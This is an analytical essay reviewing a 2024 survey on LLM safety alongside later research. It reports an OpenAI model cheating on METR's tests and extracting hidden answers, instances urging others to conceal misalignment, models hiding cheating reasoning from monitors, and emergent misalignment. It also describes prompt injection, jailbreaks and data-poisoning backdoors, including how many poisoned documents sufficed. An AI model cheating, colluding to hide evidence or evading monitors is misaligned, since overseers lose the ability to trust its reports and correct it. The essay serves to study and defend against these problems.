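A small part of the theory already exists in the form of scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) falls as developers add parameters and data. In the simplest form, the loss is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the scale. The survey gives values of $\alpha$ between roughly 1/20 and 1/10 for language models. A tenfold increase in scale therefore reduces the loss by 11% to 21%, since $10^{-1/20} \approx 0.89$ and $10^{-1/10} \approx 0.79$.

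Individual abilities are much harder to predict, and one explanation is that many of them combine several skills. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the task about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). At 95% per step it completes the task 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Accuracy on each step improves gradually, but someone who tests only the whole task will see the ability appear rather suddenly.

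With a correct list of the ten skills, a developer could have forecast the jump. Anwar and colleagues point out that for several abilities of interest, researchers are unlikely to have such a list. Other researchers attribute some sudden jumps to scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers. Anwar and colleagues accept that giving partial credit can reveal steady progress, but only if someone finds the right measure before the jump and that measure tracks the ability.

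Medicine provides a reasonable objection to the strong version of the argument. Regulators approve some drugs based on clinical trials even though nobody fully understands how the drugs work. However, a language model, unlike a drug, might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

The analogy with bridge engineering also overstates what answers to the scientific questions would provide. Bridge engineers have equations that give numerical answers, while most of the survey's scientific questions ask for qualitative understanding, such as which kinds of reasoning models can learn. The survey favors qualitative insights because they may survive rapid changes in the models, and it cites Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's defense of such insights in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. It also acknowledges that turning these insights into practical recommendations would take further work.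 A developer with this knowledge would have a better idea of where to look for problems, but still couldn't certify a model the way an engineer certifies a bridge.

### In-context learning

A language model shown three invoices with their matching spreadsheet entries can usually produce the entry for a fourth. This is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples, explanations or feedback in the prompt. The model's parameters don't change, so it isn't obvious how it learns. Researchers have two competing explanations.

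One explanation is sophisticated pattern matching. Pretraining exposed the model to a huge variety of tasks, and the examples merely indicate which of them to perform. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment that Anwar and colleagues describe, in which a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carried a compact representation of the task, which then triggered the right behaviour. But theories of this kind have mainly explained learning from worked examples, and models can also learn from feedback or perform several tasks in one prompt.

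The other explanation is that pretraining has created a learning algorithm inside the network, which runs whenever the model reads a prompt. This is mesa-optimisation, and simple algebra shows how it could work. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$, and the task is to find a number $w$ such that $y = wx$. The error to minimise is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

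Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, changes $w$ in the direction that reduces the error fastest. One step of size $\eta$, starting from $w = 0$, gives

$$w = \eta \sum_i x_i y_i$$

so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$wx = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i x)$$

This is a sum over the examples in the prompt, where the weight of each answer $y_i$ depends on the product of its input and the new input. A simplified attention head computes a sum of this form. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, $w$ is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for $x = 3$ is 6. The network has learned to double the input without any change to its parameters.

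Other researchers have studied much more complex cases than this toy one. One proof the survey reviews shows that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out $L$ steps of gradient descent on a small neural network if the transformer has $2L$ layers. But such a proof only shows what a transformer could do with suitable parameters. Even for problems as simple as fitting a line, researchers disagree about whether trained transformers use gradient descent or a faster algorithm.

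The answer matters for safety because developers rely on training to remove unwanted behaviour. If a prompt can only select tasks that the model already knows from pretraining, developers have a very large but finite job of finding the dangerous tasks and training the model not to do them. If the model contains a general learning algorithm, a prompt might reteach a dangerous task that training had removed. The algorithm would also be optimizing a learned objective, which might differ from the one the developer intended.

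In the extreme case, the right prompt could get a model to do anything, and no amount of finetuning would make it safe against every prompt. Petrov and colleagues (2024), whom Anwar and colleagues cite, proved that a relatively small transformer can approximate any continuous function with the right prompt. The result is worrying, but the proof uses hand-picked parameters and unrealistically long prompts. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a model.

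More recent work suggests that both explanations can be partly right. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on mixtures of simple tasks, such as linear regression, and compared their answers with those of two idealised predictors. One assumes the current task is among those in the training data, and the other allows for any task of the same general kind. A weighted average of the two matched the transformers' answers almost perfectly throughout training.

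The weights depended on how well each predictor fitted the data and how complex it was. Transformers could move from the general strategy to the memorising one during training, and this took much longer when the training tasks were more varied. So whether a model matches patterns or learns may depend on how developers train it. Lubana is also a major contributor to the survey, which calls for a theory of this kind and for tests in settings closer to real language. However, this result comes from simple tasks like the ones the survey criticises.

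Two studies cited in the survey hint that developers could adjust in-context learning. In one, very long training made the ability fade, and in the other, instruction tuning made the prompt less likely to override what models had learned in training. A model that did not use new information in its prompt would be harder to corrupt, but it would also be less useful for tasks that depend on that information, such as processing invoices.

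### Estimating what a model can do

A language model can fail a test for different reasons, but a benchmark score records the same failure in each case. The model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it as the developer intends. Safety finetuning can also cause the failure, because it often suppresses an ability without removing it.

Intuitions about what people can do don't help much with language models, because the models' abilities have what Anwar and colleagues call a different "shape". GPT-4 was much worse at a counting task when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was 100. But Gemini 1.5 could learn to translate into Kalamang, a language new to it, from teaching materials in its prompt, while a person might need several weeks of study.

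Researchers also lack an agreed definition of a capability. The survey sketches three, and addition is a convenient example for comparing them. The first ties an ability to a set of inputs:

$$f|_A \approx g$$

This means that the model $f$ behaves like the function $g$, here addition, on inputs in the set $A$, such as whole numbers below a million. Suppose the model correctly answers 300 sums chosen at random from this set. If its true error rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$, so the tester can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. But the test doesn't justify the same confidence for larger numbers, or for sums chosen to make the model fail.

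Under another definition, a model can add if some part of its network computes sums, whether or not that part is ever active. This would be the most useful definition for finding dangerous abilities that finetuning has only suppressed, but researchers can't yet search large models reliably enough to apply it. The remaining approach, taken from psychology, is to test many models on many tasks and look for a few underlying factors that account for the differences in their scores. These factors may help predict performance on new tasks even if they don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as an ability.

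All three would need a lot of work before they could support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A better prompt or further training can reveal an ability, but if neither does, the tester may just not have found the right prompt or training method. Successful prompts can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a model can add, and a prompt explains in detail how to multiply by repeated addition. If the model then multiplies correctly, it's unclear whether it could multiply all along or just learned how from the prompt.

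In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, had the opposite difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not interpret the model's successes. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

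METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the time horizon depends enormously on how one scores these attempts:

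| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Transformer notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Neither way of scoring measures ability very well. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, and counting it as success overstates its ability if it couldn't. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

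METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI supplied those scores, and its communications and legal teams had to approve the publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

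One open question in the survey is how to separate failures of capability from failures of alignment. METR's result shows that the question should also cover successes, because a misaligned model can score too high as well as too low. Both errors would remain even if no test questions had leaked into the training data.

METR found the overt cheating partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious misbehaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they could have learned to evade detection. It had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. METR says that testing before release cannot rule out such evasion, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. This supports the survey's warning about relying on tests alone, but internal access does not guarantee scientific understanding,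 since an outsider could read every monitoring log and still not know why the model cheats.

### Why safe agents may not make a safe group

An LLM agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, that plans and acts with little supervision. Even if developers could make each agent safe, a group of them might still be unsafe.

Anwar and colleagues begin with game theory. Suppose ten agents, each working for a different customer, share a database. An agent can flood the database with requests, which saves it three minutes but slows all ten agents down by one minute each. Flooding therefore leaves an agent two minutes better off whatever the others do. But if all ten flood the database, each saves three minutes and loses ten, so every customer ends up seven minutes worse off, even though each agent did what its customer wanted in the narrow sense of choosing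 the faster option.

Groups can also fail because their members are too similar. Pretraining is so expensive that many agents share the same underlying model. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of errors, all three miss the same error only 0.1% of the time. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spots, the figure could be as high as 10%. As one remedy, the survey suggests giving the copies different personalities or ethical principles in their prompts, but it leaves open whether this would make them different enough. However, similar agents might find it easier to cooperate.

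Cooperation itself can harm people outside the group. Simple pricing programs have already colluded in real markets. Language models could also hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Motwani and colleagues (2024), whom the survey cites, found that hidden communication could arise among agents even when they were explicitly told not to collude. They suggest that it may emerge without any intention to deceive, simply because it helps the agents do better at their task.

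Economists and computer scientists have studied remedies for such problems, including contracts, reputations and punishments. Most of this research assumes agents with an explicit objective, which they learn to pursue mainly by trial and error. Language models learn mostly from human text and have no explicit objective, so it's uncertain how well the remedies will work for them.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol describes a recent case. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of AI models and reported incidents to METR, including attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

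These attempts are evidence that a model may try to involve others in hiding misbehaviour, which a test of one instance with nobody to instruct could not reveal. They are weaker evidence for the claim in the survey's title for this challenge, "Multi-Agent Safety Is Not Assured by Single-Agent Safety", because that claim is about individually safe agents, and an agent that asks another to conceal evidence is hardly safe. The database example is invented, but it illustrates the problem more directly because no agent in it does anything wrong.

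### Whether agents belong under scientific understanding

The survey puts agents in the scientific category on the grounds that researchers should understand the risks before agents come into wide use. This was sensible in early 2024, when there were few agents to study and even basic facts about them were unknown. Some of the questions are clearly scientific, such as what drives agents to improve with experience and whether groups of agents show abilities that no member has alone.

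Most of the 15 questions about agents and groups of agents are about building or measuring something. They include how to make agents act more cautiously when an instruction is incomplete, how to train them not to collude, and whether "watchdog" agents could detect collusion among others. These have more in common with the survey's second category, which covers finetuning, evaluation and security, than with the scientific one.

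Monitoring is the clearest case of related material being spread across the categories. Anwar and colleagues want researchers to treat the agent as an adversary of the monitoring system and to combine several monitors in case one fails. Computer security specialists already work this way, and they would probably look for the problem next to jailbreaks and backdoors. Accountability for agents appears under governance. A company deciding whether to let agents run unsupervised would need all of this material and would have to collect it from all three categories.

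"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" acknowledges that its division into sections makes connected problems look more separate than they are, especially those involving social questions. It could have kept the questions about why agents behave as they do under science and moved the monitoring and containment of agents to methods. That arrangement seems better, because a developer can work on preventing agents from colluding without waiting for a scientific explanation of why they do.

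## The 2024 survey on methods: training, evaluation, interpretation and attack

The survey's methods category covers the shortcomings of existing ways to train, test, explain and protect language models. Across its six challenges, current techniques generally do some good, but nobody can yet rely on them for assurance. Anwar and colleagues accept, for example, that finetuning has improved models' behaviour, but they doubt that the improvement holds in situations nobody has tested.

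### Six weak sources of assurance

Removing insulting text from the pretraining data could keep a model from learning to insult people. Most filters use hand-written rules or simple classifiers, but whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. Filters therefore miss a lot of harmful text and remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about marginalised groups. Some unpleasant text has to stay anyway, because a model should know that slavery and genocide happened.

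Developers can label harmful text instead of deleting it. They put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each passage during pretraining, and later have the model continue from the "good" marker. The model can then learn from harmful text without imitating it. Google used this method in PaLM 2, but only for limited purposes such as reducing toxic language.

Finetuning often leaves a model's unwanted abilities in place, and a small amount of further training on bad examples can undo its effects. One study in the survey compared models before and after finetuning and found large changes in the probabilities of only a few tokens, mostly those related to disclaimers and conversational style. The changes were largest near the start of an answer, and later in the answer the finetuned model behaved much like the pretrained one. This may explain why many jailbreaks try to get the model to begin by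 agreeing to a request. Anwar and colleagues suggest training models to back out of answers they have already started.

Tests might reveal abilities that remain after finetuning, but they have problems too. The developer could also look inside the model, which is the aim of interpretability research. As of 2024, researchers could explain at least 95% of the variation in a model's behaviour only for toy problems such as division in modular arithmetic. Some popular interpretability methods were no better than random guessing at predicting what a model would do.

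A model may also use concepts that people don't have. Researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to expert players. The players understood the concepts but struggled to learn those that conflicted with established ideas of good play.

The last two challenges are about attackers. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so an assistant that is summarising a web page may obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in the page. This is called prompt injection. In one proposed defence, one model plans the work while another, with no power to act, reads the untrusted text. According to the survey, it is unclear how well this would work and how much less useful it would make the assistant. An attacker could also plant text in the model's training data.

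### Finetuning on one task can change behaviour on others

By 2024, researchers knew that finetuning affects a model's behaviour beyond the training examples in ways that are hard to predict. Developers finetune mostly on English text, and the resulting good behaviour carries over to many other languages but can fail in less common ones. In one controlled study of reward models, neither accuracy on familiar data nor adding a few examples of a new kind of data predicted accuracy on the new kind. The survey calls for benchmarks for understanding such patterns (question 79) and finetuning methods that generalise better (question 80).

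Good behaviour failed to spread in those cases, but Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe bad behaviour that spread widely. They finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no comment or explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

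The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and one advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero in weaker ones. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

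They trained three other groups of models for comparison:

- Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not the cause.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not show the same bad behaviour elsewhere.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not show it either if the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class.

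Since the code in the last group was identical, insecure code can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers also matters. An assistant that secretly gives a customer dangerous code looks malicious, while one that helps a teacher doesn't, and the model may learn the malice along with the code. The effect also doesn't depend on a lucky training run. *Emergent Misalignment*, a post by Betley, Tan and colleagues about the original study, reports results from ten runs for insecure code and six for each comparison group.

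The effect doesn't require code either. Betley and colleagues had a model continue number sequences under an instruction to be evil and misaligned, then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers, especially when the format of the questions resembled the training data. Other teams produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40%.

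In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, but training on the rest could still make a model misaligned. This is a serious problem for the data filters in the survey's pretraining challenge, because a person reading the remaining numbers would see nothing wrong.

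Betley and colleagues examined whether a developer could stop training after a model has learned its task but before it becomes misaligned. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it every ten training steps. After about 40 steps, the models trained on insecure code started to become more misaligned than those trained on secure code. The two groups already wrote different code by then, but they were still getting better at their tasks. Stopping at step 40 would have sacrificed some of that improvement, and the researchers don't consider early stopping a simple remedy.

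They also tested the theory that the companies' finetuning makes models vulnerable, perhaps by teaching them what misbehaviour looks like. A pretrained model without that finetuning also became misaligned, and at a higher rate. It answered every question with code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a small web program. They don't know whether the difference in rates would hold for other models.

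Later work has extended the result without finding a general fix. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure code also lowered alignment scores in two much larger Qwen models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly gave better alignment for the same success on the training data. They also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before finetuning could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Developers might one day use this activity as an early warning, though Zhang and colleagues describe it only as a potential signal.

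Developers have a partial remedy for bad training data that they know about. In its November 2025 study of cheating on coding tasks, Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it behaved much less badly elsewhere. This fits the finding about requests for insecure code. The remedy doesn't help in the more worrying case, where the developer hasn't noticed the bad data.

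The percentages are not reliable estimates for ordinary products, because the researchers chose the eight questions and every answer in the insecure-code dataset was bad. A company's data would probably contain a few bad answers among many good ones. The experiments are still strong evidence for the survey's claim that finetuning generalises unpredictably.

### Evaluations can be wrong in both directions

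The misaligned models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested them only with such requests could easily have approved them. The survey calls this kind of problem targeted training. Developers train models to behave well in familiar situations, which are also the situations they test. ChatGPT, for example, showed few stereotypes in simple tests but strong ones when researchers asked it to adopt a persona.

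A model's test score also depends on how it is prompted and what tools it can use. GPT-4's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 53.9% to 84.3% when researchers used special prompts and let it run code. Both scores are correct, but anyone who saw only the lower one would have underestimated what users could get from the model.

Contamination has the opposite effect. If test questions were in the training data, a model can remember the answers instead of working them out. GPT-4 did better on popular programming puzzles than on obscure ones, but only if the puzzles were published before its training data ended. Copies of questions also spread around the internet, so excluding the original web sources of one well-known test reduced contamination by only 1.5%.

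SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark for comparing coding models, had both kinds of error. It gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software projects and uses automatic tests to check whether the model's code changes fix each one. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

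The 59.4% figure represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. It cannot be extended to the whole benchmark because problems that models often fail are more likely than others to have bad tests. If the tests for all 82 rejected correct solutions and the other problems were sound, a perfect programmer who had not seen the original fixes would score about 84%. A model that remembered those fixes could score higher because its answers would match the ones the tests accept, so a higher score near the top of the scale could reflect better memory.

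Question 87 in the survey is how people could trust evaluations despite contamination, and question 89 is how to stop test data from leaking. The survey mentions keeping questions behind an online interface, protecting the files with passwords, and adding a distinctive string that lets developers find and remove copies. These measures might have helped with the leaked problems but not with the flawed tests, and none of the survey's seven subsections on evaluation is about faulty answer keys. Human checking can also miss flawed tests. OpenAI had hired software developers to screen the problems in 2024, which is why the benchmark's name includes "Verified".

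When there is no answer key, researchers often have another language model grade the answers. The survey reports that such graders are biased toward longer answers, answers in certain positions, and their own output. These biases could affect the research on emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* used GPT-4o to score all the models, including finetuned versions of GPT-4o. A constant bias wouldn't explain why scores fell after training on insecure code, but it could make the exact scores misleading.

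As models take on work that people can't easily check, it becomes hard to tell whether the grader is right. The survey lists several proposals for this problem, known as scalable oversight, such as having models debate each other in front of a human judge. According to the survey, many of these proposals leave out important technical details.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a good explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it includes what actually determined the answer. If it is faithful, it could avoid some of the difficulties of interpretability, since anyone can read it.

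The survey cites two studies that cast doubt on whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reaches its answer. In one, researchers gave models a misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion that a particular answer was right. The models often switched to that answer and wrote a plausible argument for it without mentioning the cue. In the other, researchers edited the reasoning partway through and found that this sometimes made little difference to the answer, as if the model had not been using the reasoning. Yet writing out the steps often makes models more accurate. The survey lists as open questions how unfaithful reasoning can still improve accuracy (question 110) and whether training that supervises the reasoning directly would make it more or less faithful (question 111).

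The models in those studies were older and wrote out their steps because they were prompted to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers repeated the test on models trained specifically to reason. They asked the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Rewarding correct answers in training made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

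At these rates, reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is weak evidence that no hint determined the answer. Suppose hints determine 100 of a model's 200 answers, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 25 of those cases and never otherwise. Of the 175 answers with no mention of a hint, hints determine 75, or 43%. Seeing no mention therefore lowers the probability that a hint determined the answer only from 50% to 43%.

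A mention of the hint, however, is conclusive in this example. Similarly, if a model writes that it will make the tests pass without fixing the program, a monitor has strong evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI detected cheating this way in the March 2025 study of its reasoning models. The hint experiments also used questions that models could answer without much written work. Reasoning may be harder to hide when a task requires many steps.

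OpenAI's study also partly answers question 111, and the answer isn't encouraging. Penalties for thinking about cheating taught the model to hide such thoughts. The survey had warned more generally that if developers train a model to look good to an interpretability method, the method may stop working while the bad behaviour continues (question 104). The experiment doesn't show that other kinds of supervision, such as rewarding sound steps instead of punishing suspicious ones, have the same effect. But it does give developers a good reason not to train a model against a monitor they rely on.

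Progress in capabilities hasn't fixed the problem. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability, or how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, had decreased in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

### Poisoned pretraining data

The survey's sixth challenge is about attackers who plant text in the training data. They may want to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them all. Betley and colleagues produced models that were broadly misaligned only when a trigger was present.

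By early 2024, researchers had poisoned the later stages of language model training, and had shown that someone could tamper with the web data behind a large vision model for about $60. Nobody had demonstrated an attack on language model pretraining. Evidence on whether larger models were more vulnerable was inconsistent. In one study of instruction tuning, larger models were easier to poison for a specific task but harder to give a general backdoor. A study of RLHF found no substantial difference between 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models.

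Zhang, Rando and colleagues provided the demonstration in October 2024 in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, which cited the survey for the open question. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the training data in most experiments. They then gave the models the usual finetuning for helpfulness and safety to see which effects would last.

Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, and another made it repeat private text from its prompt. The third had no trigger and gave the model a false belief or a preference for one brand, so it could affect any user who asked about that subject. The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

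The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive safety finetuning. This was surprising because an earlier experiment had found that such training did little to remove backdoors, though the researchers in that experiment had inserted them by finetuning, after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues add that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour, so the result doesn't prove that larger models are safe from this attack.

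Poisoning a tenth of a percent of a trillion-token training set would take a billion tokens of poisoned text. If attackers always needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data, which in the main comparison came to about 20 tokens per parameter.

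The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest models trained at the standard ratio. If success had depended on the percentage, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest models.

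The backdoor in these experiments only made the models produce gibberish. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing open model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share of the data. The same was true when they finetuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

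Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic finetuning, though they found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) credits both studies with showing that attacks persist through later training, but only Zhang and colleagues tested this. The paper correctly notes that both teams studied only what models write. It examines whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent carry out a harmful action.

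The two earlier studies give partial answers to three of the survey's questions:

| Question | What the studies found | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 126: Can finetuning stand in for pretraining in poisoning research, and what defences could work? | Resuming the training of an open model gave the same pattern as pretraining from scratch | Which defences work |
| 127: Which training stage is most vulnerable? | Poisoning can work in pretraining and in finetuning, and the number of examples matters most in both | How the stages rank, including RLHF |
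| 128: How does a model's size affect its vulnerability? | Up to 13 billion parameters, size hardly changes the number of documents needed for a simple backdoor in pretraining | Much larger models, complex behaviours, and general as opposed to narrow backdoors |

Javier Rando, a major contributor to the survey, was also a core contributor to both studies, so this progress is not evidence that the survey drew new people to the problem. The studies also required a lot of computing, and their teams included people from Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute as well as universities.

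### Answers without defences

Souly and colleagues largely answered the question about size for simple backdoors, and the answer makes a developer's job look harder. If the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their percentage, a developer can't protect a model by adding clean text and has to find the poisoned documents instead. A filter that catches 75% of 1,000 poisoned documents still leaves 250, which was enough to implant a backdoor in these experiments.

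Finding out whether, how often or why something happens can answer one of the survey's questions, but solving the problem behind it means giving developers a way to prevent it, or at least detect it in time. The survey often combines the two in one numbered question, as in question 126, so a count of answered questions would make the methods category look closer to completion than it is.

Answers are still useful to defenders. The experiments on apparent intent pointed to a way to limit emergent misalignment, and the SWE-bench audit gave people reason to stop relying on a bad test. Souly and colleagues argue that publishing their result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards. That advantage depends on a working method of inspection. The survey found in 2024 that no method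 could reliably detect and remove backdoors, and Souly and colleagues still listed defences as future work in October 2025.

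## The 2024 survey on society: values, misuse, trust, work and governance

Even a developer with reliable methods for training and testing a language model would have to decide which values to train it to follow. In their third category, Anwar and colleagues put this decision alongside misuse, trustworthiness, economic effects and governance. The two criteria are a need for mainly non-AI expertise and a view of the model as part of society. The survey names the main fields for each challenge:

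| Challenge | Main fields | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Sociology, philosophy, political science, law, policy, anthropology, psychology, economics, systems theory | 13 |
| Misuse | Security (including information security), software engineering and networking; law, policy, political science and international relations; economics, game theory and psychology; risk and impact assessment; human resources | 14 |
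| Trustworthiness | Human-computer interaction, journalism, sociology, social work, psychology, complex systems theory, philosophy, human resources | 7 |
| Economic effects | Economics, political science, sociology, human resources, risk and impact assessment, international relations, public policy | 15 |
| Governance | Law, public policy, philosophy, political science, sociology, journalism, security, information security, economics, game theory, psychology | 34 |

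The list for misuse oddly omits biology, although that challenge covers biological weapons, and the list for economic effects oddly omits education, although that challenge has a subsection on it. The first criterion is also loose. Three of the questions on misuse are about watermarks and other ways of tracing text to a model, which is mostly work for computer scientists. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that much of the category is technical.

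### Which values, and why those

Elsewhere in the survey, alignment means that a model tries to do what its developer intends. For the values challenge, Anwar and colleagues drop that assumption and ask what values a model should follow, and whose.

The usual answer is that a model should be helpful, harmless and honest, as Askell and colleagues proposed in 2021. A helpful model always tries to do what is in people's best interests, a harmless one always tries to avoid harming them, and an honest one tries to give accurate information and never to deceive. People can accept these definitions and still disagree about how a model should behave. If a patient asks a model how long she is likely to live, for example, two doctors could disagree about whether a blunt answer is in her interest.

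Other researchers have proposed human rights, cooperativeness or corrigibility (letting people correct the system or shut it down), but according to the survey very little foundational work argues for one set of values over another. OpenAI and Anthropic have experimented with asking the public which values to use. This can show which values people support, but someone still has to argue that public support is the right way to choose them.

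The right set of values may also depend on what the system is for. Corrigibility matters far more in an agent that can move money than in a chatbot that suggests recipes. A medical assistant should probably give its answer straight away, while a tutor may help more by holding it back. Another question in the survey is whether a model's values should change as it becomes more capable (question 134).

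### Seven ways to learn what people value

Developers who had agreed on a set of values would still need to convey it to the model. Anwar and colleagues list seven kinds of information they could use, and these can lead to different behaviour even for a single request. Suppose a student asks a model to write an essay that is due tomorrow:

| Kind of information | What it consists of | What the model might do |
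|---|---|---|
| Revealed preferences | What people choose from several options | Write the essay, because she picks a finished essay over an outline |
| Literal instructions | What the person asks for | Write the essay exactly as she asked |
| Inferred intentions | What the request reveals about the person's aim | Write something that will get her through the course |
| Stated preferences | How people say they want the model to behave | Suggest an outline, because she once said she wanted help with learning |
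| Informed preferences | What people would want if they were rational and knew everything relevant | Coach her through it, if she would otherwise fail the exam |
| Moral principles | A small set of rules from moral theory | Refuse to help her deceive her teacher |
| Norms | A group's shared standards | Give whatever help her college allows |

RLHF relies on revealed preferences. Anwar and colleagues suspect that developers chose these largely because they suit the algorithms and RLHF had worked. They say nobody has properly compared the advantages of revealed preferences with those of the alternatives. The alternatives have problems too. For example, nobody can observe informed preferences, because nobody knows everything relevant. The survey leaves open which kind should take precedence when they disagree (question 135), and in this case whether the student gets her essay depends on the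 answer.

### When values conflict

Anwar and colleagues describe three sources of conflict between values. Communities with different histories hold different values or rank the same values differently. One person can hold conflicting values, like an elderly driver who wants both independence and safety. People's values also change as they age, which can put them at odds with their families and their own earlier views.

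One remedy is to give the model an explicit ranking, so that harmlessness takes priority over helpfulness when the two conflict. This produces definite answers, but someone has to choose the order. A strict ranking also lets a tiny risk of harm outweigh any benefit, so a model that followed it could hardly recommend surgery.

For conflicts between communities, the survey suggests looking for common ground through international values surveys or discussions between opposing groups. It also suggests asking people to choose principles without knowing what position in society they will occupy, and recommends social choice theory, as the 2023 survey did for combining evaluators' preferences. Common ground is unlikely to be enough, since it gives the least guidance on the questions that divide people. None of these methods accounts for changes in people's values over time unless developers repeat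 them and retrain their models on the results.

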